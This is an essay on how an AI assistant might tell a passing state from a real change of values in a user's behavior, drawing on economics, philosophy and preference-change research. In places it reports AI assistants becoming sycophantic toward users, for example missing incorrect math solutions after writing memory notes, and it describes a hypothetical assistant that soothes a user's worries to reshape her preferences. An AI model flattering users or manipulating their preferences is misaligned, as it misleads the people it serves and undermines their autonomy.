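# Changed values or fixed values in a changing state: how an AI assistant should read a person's shifting behavior

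## One change in behavior, two explanations

Preference change is a shift over time in what a person wants. Philosophers and economists have long disagreed about how much apparent preference change is real, and the disagreement is now a practical problem for AI assistants. An assistant that works for the same person for months learns what that person likes, and eventually it gets a request that doesn't fit what it has learned.

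*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple case. Alice has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her be healthier and to refuse any future request she makes for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food.

Alice could type exactly the same words for two different reasons. Maybe she is having a terrible week. She has slept badly, work is piling up, and she wants something hot and salty delivered in twenty minutes. She cares about her health as much as ever, and by next Tuesday she will be glad of the old rule. Or maybe she has changed her mind about how much health matters. She has tried careful eating, decided that the benefit isn't worth the pleasure she gives up, and no longer wants the rule.

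### States, actions and reward functions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which a person ranks one option above another. Alice, for example, ranks salad above a burger. Her preferences over particular dinners derive from her values, which are more basic and lasting concerns such as health, pleasure and money.

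To reason about choices like hers, economists and computer scientists use a model called a Markov decision process, which Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out in its standard form. It has a few parts. The state is the set of facts on which an evaluation depends. Some of these lie outside the person, like the weather or the money in her account, and some inside, like hunger and fatigue. An action is something she can do. The reward function gives a number to each action in each state, and a higher number means that she wants it more. A policy is a rule that says, for every state, how likely she is to take each action. Since actions affect what happens next, the model also describes how one state leads to another, and it shrinks future rewards by a discount factor β between 0 and 1. The person then follows the policy with the highest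 expected total of

R(x₀, a₀) + β R(x₁, a₁) + β² R(x₂, a₂) + …

where x is the state and a the action at each step. Tomorrow's stomach ache can therefore count against tonight's burger, at a discount.

Usually a programmer supplies the reward function and the computer works out the policy. Inverse reinforcement learning instead starts from what people did and looks for a reward function that would make their behavior sensible. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, a team used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travelers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

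An assistant that tries the same thing with Alice's dinners faces two difficulties. First, more than one reward function can fit the same choices. Second, an observer normally sees only part of the state, so a person who always takes her best option can appear to choose partly at random. If the assistant doesn't know how Alice slept, her dinners may seem erratic when they aren't.

With these parts the two explanations become two formulas. The stable-preference reading writes Alice's wants as R(x, a): one fixed reward function, with a state x that has changed. The changed-preference reading writes them as R_θ(a). Here the subscript θ (theta) marks which reward function Alice has, and she now has a different one. Suppose, with invented numbers that already include what each meal does to her health, that her evaluations look like this:

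| | Stable-preference reading | Changed-preference reading | Salad | Fast food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First request | x = ordinary week | θ = original preferences | 5 | 2 |
| Second request | x = stressful week | θ = new preferences | 3 | 4 |

The numbers and tonight's order are the same under both readings, but the forecasts differ for when the stressful week ends. Under the stable-preference reading, Alice returns to the top row, whereas under the changed-preference reading she stays in the bottom row until something changes her preferences again.

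In practice the boundary between x and θ is blurry. Carroll and colleagues use θ for a person's whole cognitive state, meaning anything inside them that affects how they evaluate an action: preferences, beliefs, emotions. Their model, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, lets θ change over time without specifying which part changed. They leave this vague because methods that learn reward functions from human feedback also pick up moods, biases and false beliefs, and cannot reliably separate them from preferences. In their example, a person who has just eaten breakfast doesn't want the assistant to serve another one. Most people would say the person is full, but Carroll and colleagues find it debatable whether this should count as a change in the reward function.

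### Other reasons for a new request

Besides stress or a change of values, new information could explain Alice's behavior. Her doctor may have told her that her latest tests came back fine, or the burger place may have published better nutrition figures than she expected. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a person who buys fluoride toothpaste because she thinks it prevents cavities. If she stops believing that, she may well stop buying it, even though she wants healthy teeth as much as before. Carroll and colleagues agree that it would be strange to describe a pure change of belief as a change of reward function.

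Alice may also be finding out what she likes. She might never have spent a month eating salads before she made her rule. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a simplified version of this situation, in which a person repeatedly chooses among slot-machine arms with unknown payoffs. The person sees the payoff from each pull, but the robot helping them sees only which arm they pulled. Methods that treat every choice as a (slightly noisy) expression of settled preferences can fail here, because early pulls are experiments. Oddly, a person who plays better alone does not necessarily do better with the robot's help, because the robot needs choices that reveal the payoffs the person has seen. On this view, Alice's first salads are weak evidence of how much she likes salad.

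In real people, there is no sharp line between discovering a preference and forming one. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a paper on how preferences develop in contact with AI, reports that choosing changes preferences most often when they start out weak or uncertain. It also points to the passage of time. People give extra weight to the present, so a decision feels different when it is about tonight rather than the future. Alice made her rule about future dinners, but now she is deciding about tonight's.

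A change in behavior can also be noise. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, over three to five sessions. Six of the cases appeared twice in every session, with the order shuffled so that participants wouldn't recognize them. On average, people changed their answer to the same case about 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when the case involved more tradeoffs. If people waver this much on grave questions within two weeks, one out-of-character dinner order is weak evidence of anything. But the effect of tradeoffs suggests that the wavering isn't just careless clicking and that people waver when the options are close, as salad and a burger might be for Alice on an ordinary evening.

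### Two ways to get it wrong

Suppose Alice's values have changed, but the assistant attributes her request to a bad week and keeps refusing. Even if it refuses kindly, it is holding her to a rule she has thought about and given up.

A similar error shows up in tests. For *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) generated six months of conversation for each of 360 simulated users. Sometimes a life event changes a user's preferences, and the user mentions the event without stating the new preference. One user enjoys Socratic discussion until she becomes a chief executive, then wants direct frameworks. The model must then pick which of five replies suits the user now. Li and colleagues score a reply r as R(x, r; u), where x is the conversation and u the user's current preferences, so both the situation and the preferences can change. The best of 25 models picked the right reply 52.8%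 of the time. When a preference had changed, one of the four wrong replies matched the old preference. That reply would make up 25% of wrong answers if mistakes were spread evenly, but it made up more than 25% for every model.

The average was 29.2%, which is not a large excess, although it rose to 47.7% in a version with shorter histories. A follow-up with two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, is more informative. Given only the relevant conversations, they scored 27% and 58%. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised those scores by 22 and 11 points. So the models can often act on a change once the user states it, but they miss the step from "she runs a company now" to "she wants shorter answers". None of this shows a model reasoning that the user is just going through a phase, but the user still gets outdated service.

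The opposite mistake is to treat a passing state as a change of values. Alice has one bad week, the assistant notes that she prefers fast food, and it is still suggesting burgers in March despite her health problems.

In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) measured how readily assistants write such notes. They had users describe a painful event, such as losing a job or a pet, ask for kindness rather than advice, and mention a hobby where criticism hurts. Five Claude models then wrote notes for future sessions. About 48% of the notes contained an explicit rule for evaluating the user's work, and most presented the request as a standing preference rather than as part of one episode. The notes affected later tasks unrelated to the painful event. With them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 29.3% of the incorrect mathematical solutions it checked, up from 22.0%, and all five models became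 more likely to prefer the weaker of two poems when they believed the user had written it.

Liang and colleagues distinguish a full note, which records an action together with the context that made it appropriate, from a careless one, which records only the action. The assistant's note about Alice is careless in this way. In the notation above, the assistant observed something about R(x, a) for one particular x but wrote down a claim about a alone. Because the note left out what was happening to Alice that week, it implied that her values had changed, though nobody had decided that.

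A single occasion is a poor guide to a person. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) compared posts that 1,667 Reddit users had each written in three different forums. It split what a post expresses into a stable trait, a momentary state and measurement error. About 74% of the variation in the psychological profiles was within the same person across forums, and only 26% was between people. The 74% includes measurement error, and software inferred the profiles from the text, so momentary states must account for less than 74%, perhaps much less. Still, an assistant that met Alice only in the forum where she complains about work would get a distorted picture of her.

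An assistant can wait for more evidence, but then it will be slow to recognize a real change of mind. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for personalized assistants, uses a point system to attribute preferences to users from logs of likes, skips and comments. An explicit action that supports a preference earns one point, and an implicit one earns half a point. A short-term interest, of the kind that may expire with a trip or a purchase, needs 3 points. A long-term preference needs 20 points on explicit evidence and 50 on implicit evidence, and isolated contradictions count as noise. By that standard, one burger doesn't change Alice's profile, which is right if she is stressed. If she has changed her mind for good and said so once, clearly, her profile will be wrong for many dinners. A lower threshold would register that change sooner, but it would also make the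 assistant more likely to mistake stress for a change of mind.

Li and colleagues also followed 160 people for 13 weeks and asked them to rate six preferences before and after an event they had planned. After 17.5% of those events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. An assistant therefore shouldn't assume that preferences never change, but it shouldn't redraw a person's profile after every event either. The second rating came only two weeks after the first, so some of these shifts may have been passing states.

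### Lasting and counting

Even an assistant that knew which explanation was correct would not yet know how to act. A wish can count even if it is temporary. A hungry person's wish for food will be gone within the hour, once they have eaten, but nobody thinks an assistant should just wait for it to pass.

The same goes for Alice. If stress fully explains her behavior, then her fixed reward function, in the table above, ranks fast food first during a stressful week. Taken alone, the stable-preference reading is a reason to place the order. Her earlier instruction is a reason not to, because she foresaw an evening like this one and asked the assistant to refuse. Whether that instruction binds her now is a question of authority, meaning which of her preferences the assistant should act on, and predicting how long the craving will last can't answer it.

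A passing state doesn't always deserve this deference. Keswani and colleagues argue that fatigue should not affect what an AI learns from people's judgments about who should get a kidney. That seems right, because a participant's tiredness has no bearing on which patient should get it. A person's hunger, however, is relevant to whether they should get lunch. The difference is whether the state is relevant to the choice itself or only interferes with making it, and Alice's stress could plausibly be either.

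A preference doesn't deserve more weight just because it lasts, either. A smoker may want cigarettes every day for forty years and wish the whole time that she didn't. Philosophers call that wish a second-order preference, meaning a preference about which preferences to have, and some think it is a reason to criticize the craving, however long the craving lasts. Others would count only the preferences a person would have with full information, a calm mood and no errors of reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that there seems to be no easy way to find out what those would be. It is also hard to avoid paternalism when somebody else decides which of a person's preferences matter for her welfare. And strictly requiring a calm mood would exclude much of what people ask for at the end of a hard day.

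How long a change in behavior lasts doesn't reliably show whether a person's values have changed. If Alice's new job keeps her rushed and exhausted for ten years, she may eat fast food all that time without her values changing. Someone else may become a vegetarian out of conviction and lose that conviction within a month. A change of values can also come from a source the person would object to. Carroll and colleagues continue Alice's story with an assistant that soothes her worries about health because this leaves her more satisfied, until she is truly content with her unhealthy meals. Her new preference might last for the rest of her life, and the Alice who made the original request would be horrified by it.

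## The case for stable preferences in a changing state

Economists routinely explain changes in behavior by changes in prices and incomes, while assuming that tastes stay the same. If a frost doubles the price of oranges and people buy fewer of them, the higher price can explain the drop without any change in how much people like oranges. The stable-preference reading extends this reasoning to cases where no price has changed, by counting more things as part of the state, such as skill, habit, health and hunger.

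### Skill, habit and the cost of enjoyment

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed a very strong version of this idea, that tastes barely change over time or differ between people. They compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will be there next year and look the same to everyone.

Stigler and Becker start from the observation that people don't want most purchases for their own sake. A household combines purchases with time and skill to produce the things it does want, such as health, social distinction or the enjoyment of music. Stigler and Becker call these things commodities and treat people's tastes for them as fixed. Commodities aren't sold in shops, but each has a shadow price, which is what it costs the person to produce one more unit. Behavior changes when shadow prices change, even though tastes stay the same.

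Take music. The economist Alfred Marshall had remarked that the more good music people hear, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker explain the same fact with a constant taste. A person gets utility (economists' word for the number a reward function assigns) from music appreciation M and from everything else, Z:

U = U(M, Z)

This function never changes. Appreciation comes from hours of listening, t, and from "music capital", S, which is the person's accumulated ability to enjoy what they hear:

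M = M(t, S)

An hour of listening to music produces more appreciation when S is larger, and S grows with past listening and with education. Suppose an hour of a listener's time is worth $30. As a novice, she gets one unit of appreciation per hour, and after some years she gets three. The cost of a unit falls from $30 to $10, so she consumes more appreciation. (The novice's real price is somewhat below $30 because her hour also builds capital for later.) Each unit now takes a third of the time, so she will spend more hours on music only if her consumption of appreciation more than triples.

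With heroin the effect runs the other way. The commodity is euphoria, and each use depletes the capital that produces it. Say that one dose first yields 10 units of euphoria and later only 5. Euphoria has become more expensive, so the user cuts back from 10 units to 8, but 8 units now take 1.6 doses. The user takes more heroin and gets less euphoria, though their tastes haven't changed. This happens only if the demand for euphoria is fairly insensitive to its price, so Stigler and Becker predict that a tax on a harmfully addictive good should reduce addicts' use only a little, while a tax on a beneficially addictive one should reduce it a lot.

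Jacobs (2016) reports an obvious objection in *Accounting for Changing Tastes*, a survey of economic theories of unstable preferences. If addicts have fixed tastes and choose rationally, they should be content, yet some check into rehabilitation centers. Becker answered in 1992 that addicts may have made the best choice they could without knowing how strongly the next dose would hook them. That seems plausible for a first-time user, but less so for someone who relapses after treatment, already knowing a good deal about what the drug does to them.

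An assistant can drop the theory's claim that everyone has the same tastes and keep the claim that Alice's tastes are stable. On that view, she wants health, pleasure and some rest every week. In a bad week, forty minutes of cooking is much harder for her than usual, so she chooses healthy dinners less often, just as she would buy fewer oranges if a frost raised their price.

### When the state changes what things are worth

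In these examples, the state affects what a person must give up to get something. It can also affect how much the thing is worth to them once they have it, which economists call state-dependent utility. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, discusses a case from Robert Aumann's letter to the decision theorist Leonard Savage. Mr. Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. In one version, his utility for m dollars is m if she lives, but if she dies he becomes more cautious and his utility is √m.

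Suppose he can choose between $30 for certain and a coin toss for $100 or nothing. If his wife lives, the toss is worth 50 to him and the certain $30 is worth 30, so he tosses. If she dies, the toss is worth 5 and the $30 is worth about 5.5, so he takes the $30. He could have written down both formulas before the operation. One fixed reward function covers both outcomes if the state includes whether his wife survives.

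Baccelli worries that an observer who ignores this will misread Mr. Smith. If money would mean nothing to him after her death, he won't bet on her dying, however likely he thinks it is. An observer who inferred his beliefs from his bets would think he was more confident of her survival than he is.

Insurance economists commonly let utility depend on health, and some have tried to measure the effect. Finkelstein, Luttmer and Notowidigdo (2013), in *What Good Is Wealth Without Health?*, found that extra spending is worth less to people with more chronic diseases, with a 95% confidence interval for the decline of 2 to 17%. A European study, *Health and the Marginal Utility of Consumption*, found that extra spending is worth more to people who have trouble with everyday activities. The two studies measure poor health differently, so both could be right. Either way, an assistant can't work out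 by reasoning alone whether a state will make someone value something more or less.

### Hunger as distance from a set point

Bodily needs are the clearest case, because there the rule connecting state and reward can be very simple. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, start from the fact that bodies keep quantities like temperature and glucose near a set point. They define drive as the distance from the set point, and the reward of an outcome as the amount by which it reduces drive. With one bodily quantity at level H, a set point H\*, and a meal that adds K, the simplest version is:

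drive(H) = |H\* − H|

reward = drive(H) − drive(H + K)

If the set point is 100 and the meal adds 20, then at level 60 the meal cuts the drive from 40 to 20, for a reward of 20. At level 95, it takes the person past the set point to 115, so the drive rises from 5 to 15 and the reward is −10. Someone who accepts the meal at noon and refuses the same meal at one o'clock has followed the same rule both times.

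In this simplest version, the meal is also worth 20 at level 40, although a starving person presumably values it more. Keramati and Gutkin's general formula fixes this by letting the drive grow faster than the distance. If the drive grows with the square of the distance, the meal is worth 1,200 at level 60 and 2,000 at level 40. For suitable settings, the formula also makes one need reduce the rewards of satisfying another, and they cite evidence that hunger inhibits sexual behavior.

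Their model also reproduces an experiment with thirsty animals that had learned to peck a green key for water. When the experimenters switched off the green key and made a new yellow key deliver the water, pecking at the yellow key rose and later fell. In the model, the animals first learn that the yellow key delivers water, and then they stop being thirsty. The animals' reward rule is the same at the end as at the beginning, though someone who saw only the pecks might describe a new enthusiasm followed by boredom.

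The rule alone does not explain why people keep eating tasty food when they are full. Keramati and Gutkin account for this by adding a term T to the reward of very palatable foods, regardless of the body's state. If T is 15 for a burger, the burger is worth −10 + 15 = 5 at level 95, and the person eats it without being hungry.

### What an assistant gains

An assistant that knows how Alice's wants depend on her state can anticipate when they will reverse. In a 1998 field experiment by Read and Van Leeuwen, office workers chose a snack to receive a week later, when they would be either hungry or full. Those who expected to be hungry chose unhealthy snacks more often. After the week had passed, the experimenters pretended to have lost the list and asked everyone to choose again. Workers who were hungry then also leaned toward unhealthy snacks. An assistant that knew when someone had last eaten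 could anticipate much of this.

An assistant that assumes stable preferences can also keep what it has learned. Suppose Alice has five bad weeks a year. An assistant that treats each one as a change of values starts over when the week begins, with only a handful of dinners to learn from, and again when it ends. If it files those dinners under "stressful week" instead, it has about 35 of them by the end of the year and knows her stressed habits fairly well. It can also use what it learned in other weeks about preferences that don't depend on stress, such as her dislike of olives. In the Reddit study by Harry and colleagues, the same person varied so much from one forum to the next that an assistant that took each fluctuation for a new person would constantly be starting over.

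### Time or state

An adviser who can predict a reversal must still decide which preference to follow. Krügel and Uhl (2023), in *The behavioral economics of dynamically inconsistent behavior*, explain that economists usually decide based on what caused the reversal. If the passing of time alone caused it, because people give extra weight to the present, economists favor the earlier plan on the ground that temptation distorts the later choice. If a change of state caused it, they favor the later preference because the person will experience the result in that state. For example, if someone will be hungry when they eat a snack, their preferences when hungry determine what it is worth.

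Under this advice, the assistant should refuse Alice's order if time changed her wish and place it if stress did. But an observer can rarely tell which happened, because a person's state can't change without time passing. Krügel and Uhl know of only one study that tried to separate the two causes, their own experiment on getting up early. In it, people valued early-morning sleep differently when rested than when unrested, and the passing of time couldn't explain the difference.

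Krügel and Uhl think the usual advice is a bad convention. An adviser who dislikes one of the two preferences can nearly always find the diagnosis that labels it a bias. They also doubt the standard explanation for why people choose "wrongly" in advance of a change of state. According to that explanation, people mispredict. They know which way their wants will shift but underestimate how far, so their forecast lands between their present evaluation and their future one:

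forecast = (1 − α) × future value + α × present value

where α, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the error. In the invented table of Alice's evaluations, salad falls from 5 to 3 in a stressful week and fast food rises from 2 to 4. With α at one half, the calm Alice forecasts 4 for salad and 3 for fast food. She expects to go on preferring salad, and she is wrong. On this account her rule was partly a mistake, and placing the order corrects it.

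But she would have given the same instruction if she had forecast the evening perfectly and disapproved of it. Krügel and Uhl point out that the experiments never offered people a way to bind themselves, so nobody knows how many would have taken it. One study of smokers hints at disapproval. Smokers who had just smoked predicted their later urge about as well as smokers who were already craving, yet they asked for less money to put off a future cigarette by five minutes. They seem to have known how they would feel and refused to give it full weight.

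The economist Thomas Schelling recalled that as a boy he saw a film about an Antarctic explorer and decided to toughen himself by sleeping with one fewer blanket. Every night he woke up cold and swore to put it back, but at bedtime, when he was warm, he took it off again. It is hard to believe that he mispredicted the cold every night.

Krügel and Uhl conclude that neither preference is the true one and that outsiders should interfere less. A government can follow that advice more easily than Alice's assistant can, because the assistant has to either place the order or refuse it.

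### Can a hidden state explain anything?

Keramati and Gutkin's first rule didn't fit people who overeat, so they added T. A critic may object that such repairs have no limit. Jacobs argues that stable preferences can fit any sequence of choices if the assumed structure is complex enough. If no relevant factor seems to have changed, a theorist can always suppose that an unobservable one did. Jacobs quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who saw little difference between saying that listening makes music more relaxing and saying that listening changes the taste for music. Jacobs calls the theory practically irrefutable and no improvement on saying that tastes change arbitrarily, because the modeler can freely choose the commodities, the amounts of capital and how the capital works.

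Stigler and Becker concede that nobody can prove their thesis directly, and defend it instead as a rule of method. An economist who attributes a change in behavior to a change in taste stops investigating there, while one who assumes stable tastes has to keep looking, "often long and frustratingly", for a change in costs or circumstances. They ask readers to judge the rule by whether this search produces more useful results.

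This is a good reply as long as the search for causes can fail. Bodily drives meet that standard because researchers can measure glucose or temperature separately from the eating they are trying to explain. Music capital meets it less well because it is hard to measure apart from the enjoyment it is supposed to produce, although the addiction theory's prediction about taxes can be tested. An assistant that attributes Alice's order to stress should also make a testable prediction. Her deadline is Friday, so it should expect her to order salads again by the middle of next week. If she is still ordering burgers after three quiet weeks and the assistant now supposes some worry she has never mentioned, it is using the rule to ignore her rather than to search for causes.

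Strohmaier and Messerli acknowledge in *Preference Change* that the complaint about arbitrary assumptions also applies to theories in which tastes change, though they endorse the philosopher Richard Bradley's reply that the assumptions needed to keep tastes fixed may be just as ad hoc. They are convinced that basic preferences do change, but they still recommend considering explanations like Stigler and Becker's, because it is too easy to invent a change of preference whenever behavior is puzzling. Checking Alice's calendar before rewriting her profile would take an assistant very little effort.

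## The case that values themselves change

Suppose the assistant checks Alice's calendar and finds nothing unusual. Work is quiet, she has slept well for weeks, and her doctor's advice hasn't changed. Alice explains that after a year of salads she has thought it over and cares less about living to ninety. The assistant could still imagine some hidden worry, but her explanation is simpler.

The view that values change is easiest to defend in a modest form. Its defenders can accept that most new requests come from new circumstances or information. They need only some cases that neither explains. Stigler and Becker's thesis of constant tastes rules out any such cases. Hargreaves Heap (2024), in *What to Do about Preference Change?*, points out that economics has largely ignored preference change, although it complicates both explaining what people do and advising them.

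The dispute is about fundamental preferences, which a person doesn't hold for the sake of any other preference. If Alice gives up her cholesterol tablets because she learns that they don't work, her fundamental preferences haven't changed, but they may have if she comes to care less about staying well.

Information can change a person's values without giving them a reason for the change. Suppose Alice's friend, who is her age, dies. Alice already knew that people her age die, and she doesn't revise her estimate of her own risk. Yet afterwards she cares more about pleasant dinners and less about her cholesterol. The news caused this change, but she didn't reason her way to it from the news and what she already wanted.

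People's preferences also depend on their brains, and heroin, brain injury, pregnancy and growing up all alter brains. It would be surprising if none of these ever altered what a person fundamentally wants. But a change in the brain doesn't prove that a particular person's values have changed, because it might affect only their mood or their tolerance for a drug.

### Bradley's three models

Bradley (2009), in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, examines how much behavior fixed tastes can explain by comparing three models of how people revise their preferences. An invented example shows the difference. Suppose Alice gets 6 units of pleasure from a burger and 3 from a salad. The salad is safe, but the burger may damage her health, which she counts as a loss of 16. Then

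value of burger = 6 − (chance of damage × badness of damage)

If she puts the chance at one half, the burger is worth −2 and she orders the salad. Each model offers a different way for the burger to overtake it:

| Model | What changes | Chance of damage | Badness of damage | Value of burger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Starting point) | | 1/2 | 16 | −2 |
| Classical conditioning | A test shows that burgers are safe for her | 0 | 16 | 6 |
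| Jeffrey conditioning | She decides that she has overrated the risk | 1/10 | 16 | 4.4 |
| Generalized conditioning | She minds ill health less | 1/2 | 4 | 4 |

In classical conditioning, a person learns a fact and adjusts her other beliefs to fit it. Her fundamental desires stay fixed, as do her prior beliefs, including her view of what each possible fact would imply. This covers the test result but can't cover a case where Alice changes her order without learning anything new.

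Jeffrey conditioning, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey devised, lets Alice shift her probabilities without becoming certain of anything. She would usually do this in response to uncertain evidence, such as something she half remembers. But in *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*, Bradley argues that people can also revise a conditional belief, such as the chance of damage if they eat a burger, when no new fact accounts for the change. Alice may decide that she has been too gloomy. Many apparent changes of value could be changes of belief like this one, which a defender of fixed tastes can accept. The fixed-tastes model fails only if Alice would give the same odds of damage as last year but the prospect bothers her less.

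Generalized conditioning also allows for a change of values, because information, prior beliefs and fundamental desires can all change. But a change in a fundamental desire should affect everything a person values for its sake. Anyone who explains Alice's choice of a burger by saying that she now minds ill health a quarter as much should also expect her tablets and her morning run to matter less to her, insofar as she takes the tablets and runs for her health.

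Generalized conditioning fits the most cases because it lets the most things vary, so the fit is not much of an achievement. Grüne-Yanoff, in *Preference change and conservatism*, calls Bradley's model unrealistic and objects that it neglects an important mechanism of change and ignores relevant information, such as how similar the old and new preferences are. The model also doesn't explain what shifted Alice's attitude to ill health, only how her other preferences should follow once it has shifted.

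### Which properties motivate a person

*Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List, 2010) proposes that only some of an option's properties motivate a person at a given time, and that the person's preferences can change when different properties start to motivate them. It calls the set of motivating properties the person's motivational state, M. Someone who has suffered from gallstones may start choosing food by whether it is healthy and lose interest in whether it tastes rich, though the food has the same properties as before.

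The person also has a weighing relation, which ranks combinations of properties and stays fixed. To compare two options, she keeps only their motivating properties and looks up which combination ranks higher:

x is at least as good as y in state M exactly when {properties in M that x has} ≥ {properties in M that y has}

Dietrich and List use cakes that may be sweet, healthy, both or neither. For Alice, let the properties be "healthy" and "comforting", and suppose that her weighing relation is

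{healthy, comforting} > {healthy} > {comforting} > { }

The salad is healthy but not comforting, and the burger is comforting but not healthy. In an ordinary week both properties motivate her, so she weighs health against comfort and orders the salad. In a terrible week only comfort motivates her. The salad then has nothing that motivates her, so she orders the burger, though she may still know it is unhealthy. Dietrich and List leave open whether a property stops motivating someone because they forget it or because it no longer stirs any feeling in them.

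They prove that one weighing relation can represent all of a person's shifting preferences if she meets two conditions. She must be indifferent between options with the same motivating properties. And when a new property starts to motivate her, it must not alter her ranking of two options that both lack it. If Alice begins to care about spiciness, for example, that shouldn't affect her choice between two mild dishes. They also assume that whenever two sets of properties can each be her motivational state, their overlap can be too.

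Like hidden states, motivating properties could be used to explain anything after the fact. Dietrich and List reply that the model becomes testable once someone adds a hypothesis, such as one about which situations make which properties motivating. Even a limit on the number of motivating properties is enough. If at most three can motivate a person at once, she can sort her options into no more than eight levels, because three yes-or-no properties have eight combinations.

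Dietrich and List think new information can't explain the same reversals, at least not in general. Learning rules out possibilities, so a person who learns something shouldn't keep switching back, but Alice may switch with every bad week. Dietrich and List also describe a man fighting an alcohol addiction who stays out of a bar because he predicts that the tempting properties of wine will start to motivate him once he is inside. If nothing but new information could change his mind, he wouldn't need to stay out. Alice's request that the assistant refuse her future orders looks like the same sort of precaution.

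These arguments work against the claim that every change of preference is a change of information, but not against the stable-preference reading, which never relied on information alone, since becoming hungry isn't learning a fact. A defender of that reading can treat the set of motivating properties, M, as part of the state x and let the weighing relation supply the fixed reward function. On this account, Alice's preferences haven't changed.

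Dietrich and List themselves suggest a version of this reply, in which a person may have fixed preferences over options as she perceives them, while her situation changes what she perceives. Someone who can't tell a caffè latte from an Australian flat white is indifferent between them, and may come to prefer one after noticing the difference. They say the choice between the two descriptions is partly a matter of taste, and that psychology may have to settle it.

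So Dietrich and List's model is weaker support for changing values than it may seem, because a person's weighing relation never changes in it. The model also excludes the Alice with the empty calendar, who has both health and comfort in view, cares about both, and picks the burger. Her weighing relation ranks {healthy} above {comforting}, so it would have to change for her to make that choice, and Dietrich and List don't describe how it could. But it is hard to see why a person must weigh health against comfort the same way at sixty as at thirty.

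### Desires that don't depend on lasting

The stable-preference reading explains some desires more easily than others. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a desire that is conditional on its own persistence. He wants to swim when the moon rises, but only if he still wants to swim then. If the desire fades before moonrise, he loses nothing by not swimming. A fixed reward function R can represent this because the state x includes whether he feels like swimming, and R gives the swim a high number if he does and a low one if he doesn't. He would have agreed to both numbers in the afternoon. Most wishes for food are similar, since people who plan lunch at breakfast usually want to eat it only if they are hungry by then.

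Many desires lack this condition. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger on a train who tells him her ambitions. By the end of the journey he strongly wants her to succeed, though he knows that they will never meet again and that he will soon stop thinking about it. In a longer example, he imagines spending fifty years working to save Venice and giving money to a preservation fund. All that time, he wants Venice saved even if he should one day stop caring about it. Then he develops a new passion and does stop caring.

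For fifty years he would have rated another payment to the fund highly even in the state where he no longer cares, because he wanted the city saved in that case too. Now that he is in that state, he rates the payment at zero. The state and the action are the same in both ratings, but R(x, a) can give them only one number.

Parfit's donor allowed for the possibility that he would stop caring about Venice and wanted the payment made regardless, so his earlier rating wasn't simply a bad forecast, as a defender of stable preferences might claim. The defender could instead let R depend on whether the devoted man or the indifferent one is doing the rating. R can then fit both ratings, but the two men still disagree about what the payment is worth. Or perhaps the donor had a deeper, constant desire to serve some good cause, and Venice was merely the one at hand. This is sometimes true of people,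 but if the devoted man would have refused a pill that made him equally devoted to chess, then not just any cause would have satisfied him.

Alice's original instruction resembles the desire about Venice more than the swim. She asked the assistant to refuse requests that she would make later, so she wanted her health protected even on evenings when she would want something else. Unless she mispredicted what those evenings would be like, she now rates a burger on such an evening higher than she did when she gave the instruction.

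The conflict is sharper when desires rest on ideals. Parfit borrows the philosopher Thomas Nagel's example of a young man who values sex, spontaneity and frequent risks, and expects to value security, status and wealth in twenty years. Parfit argues that if the young man thinks those later values are worthless, he can't rationally give them the same weight as his present ones. He sees his future love of security as a mistake he is going to make, unlike a future need for reading glasses. If he instead believes he will be wiser by then, Parfit notes, he has in effect already changed his mind.

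### Bykvist's marriage case

When an earlier and a later self disagree like this, it would help to have a standard that belongs to neither. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-being and Changing Preferences*, describes a case in which one is hard to find. A man is considering marriage. If he marries, he will adopt perfectionist ideas about marriage, find that his own falls short, and prefer to be single. If he stays single, he will have more relaxed standards and prefer to be married. Bykvist represents cases of this type with numbers, where a positive number means that the person favors a life and a negative one that he disfavors it:

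| | His rating of married life | His rating of single life |
|---|---|---|
| If he marries | −2 | 0 |
| If he stays single | 8 | 6 |

Going by his actual preferences won't settle the choice, because whichever life he picks, he will prefer the other. Better information might help if he wants to marry only on the condition that he will keep wanting to be married. It may not help if he believes marriage is sacred, because then he favors it whether or not he will keep favoring it. He could also say, truly, that single life is better relative to his married self and married life is better relative to his single self, but he still wouldn't know whether to propose.

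A fixed reward function could store all four numbers. It wouldn't tell him which row to use.

Bykvist's own answer is that only a person's feelings about a life while leading it count towards how good it is for them. That means comparing −2 for marriage with 6 for single life, so the man should stay single, even though he will then wish he were married. This standard is usable, but it requires Bykvist to give up the idea that a person's preferences between two lives determine which is better for them. The comparison is easy here because the man would dislike one life and like the other. If he would like both, he would have to compare how strongly two different people he might become would feel.

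Alice could be in the same position. Perhaps after a year of following her rule she would long for burgers, and after a year without it she would worry about her health and wish she had kept the rule. If an assistant tried each policy and then asked her about it, she would say both times that it should have done the opposite.

### Preferences made when someone asks

Alice may not have had a ranking of tonight's dinners before she thought about ordering, though both readings assume she did. On the constructed-preference view, people form many of their preferences only when they have to choose or answer a question, from whatever considerations come to mind then.

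People probably don't have all their preferences worked out in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person choosing among five objects. If she knows which one she likes best, she doesn't need to rank the other four. A delivery app with 300 dishes has 44,850 possible pairs to compare, and Alice has probably thought about a few dozen.

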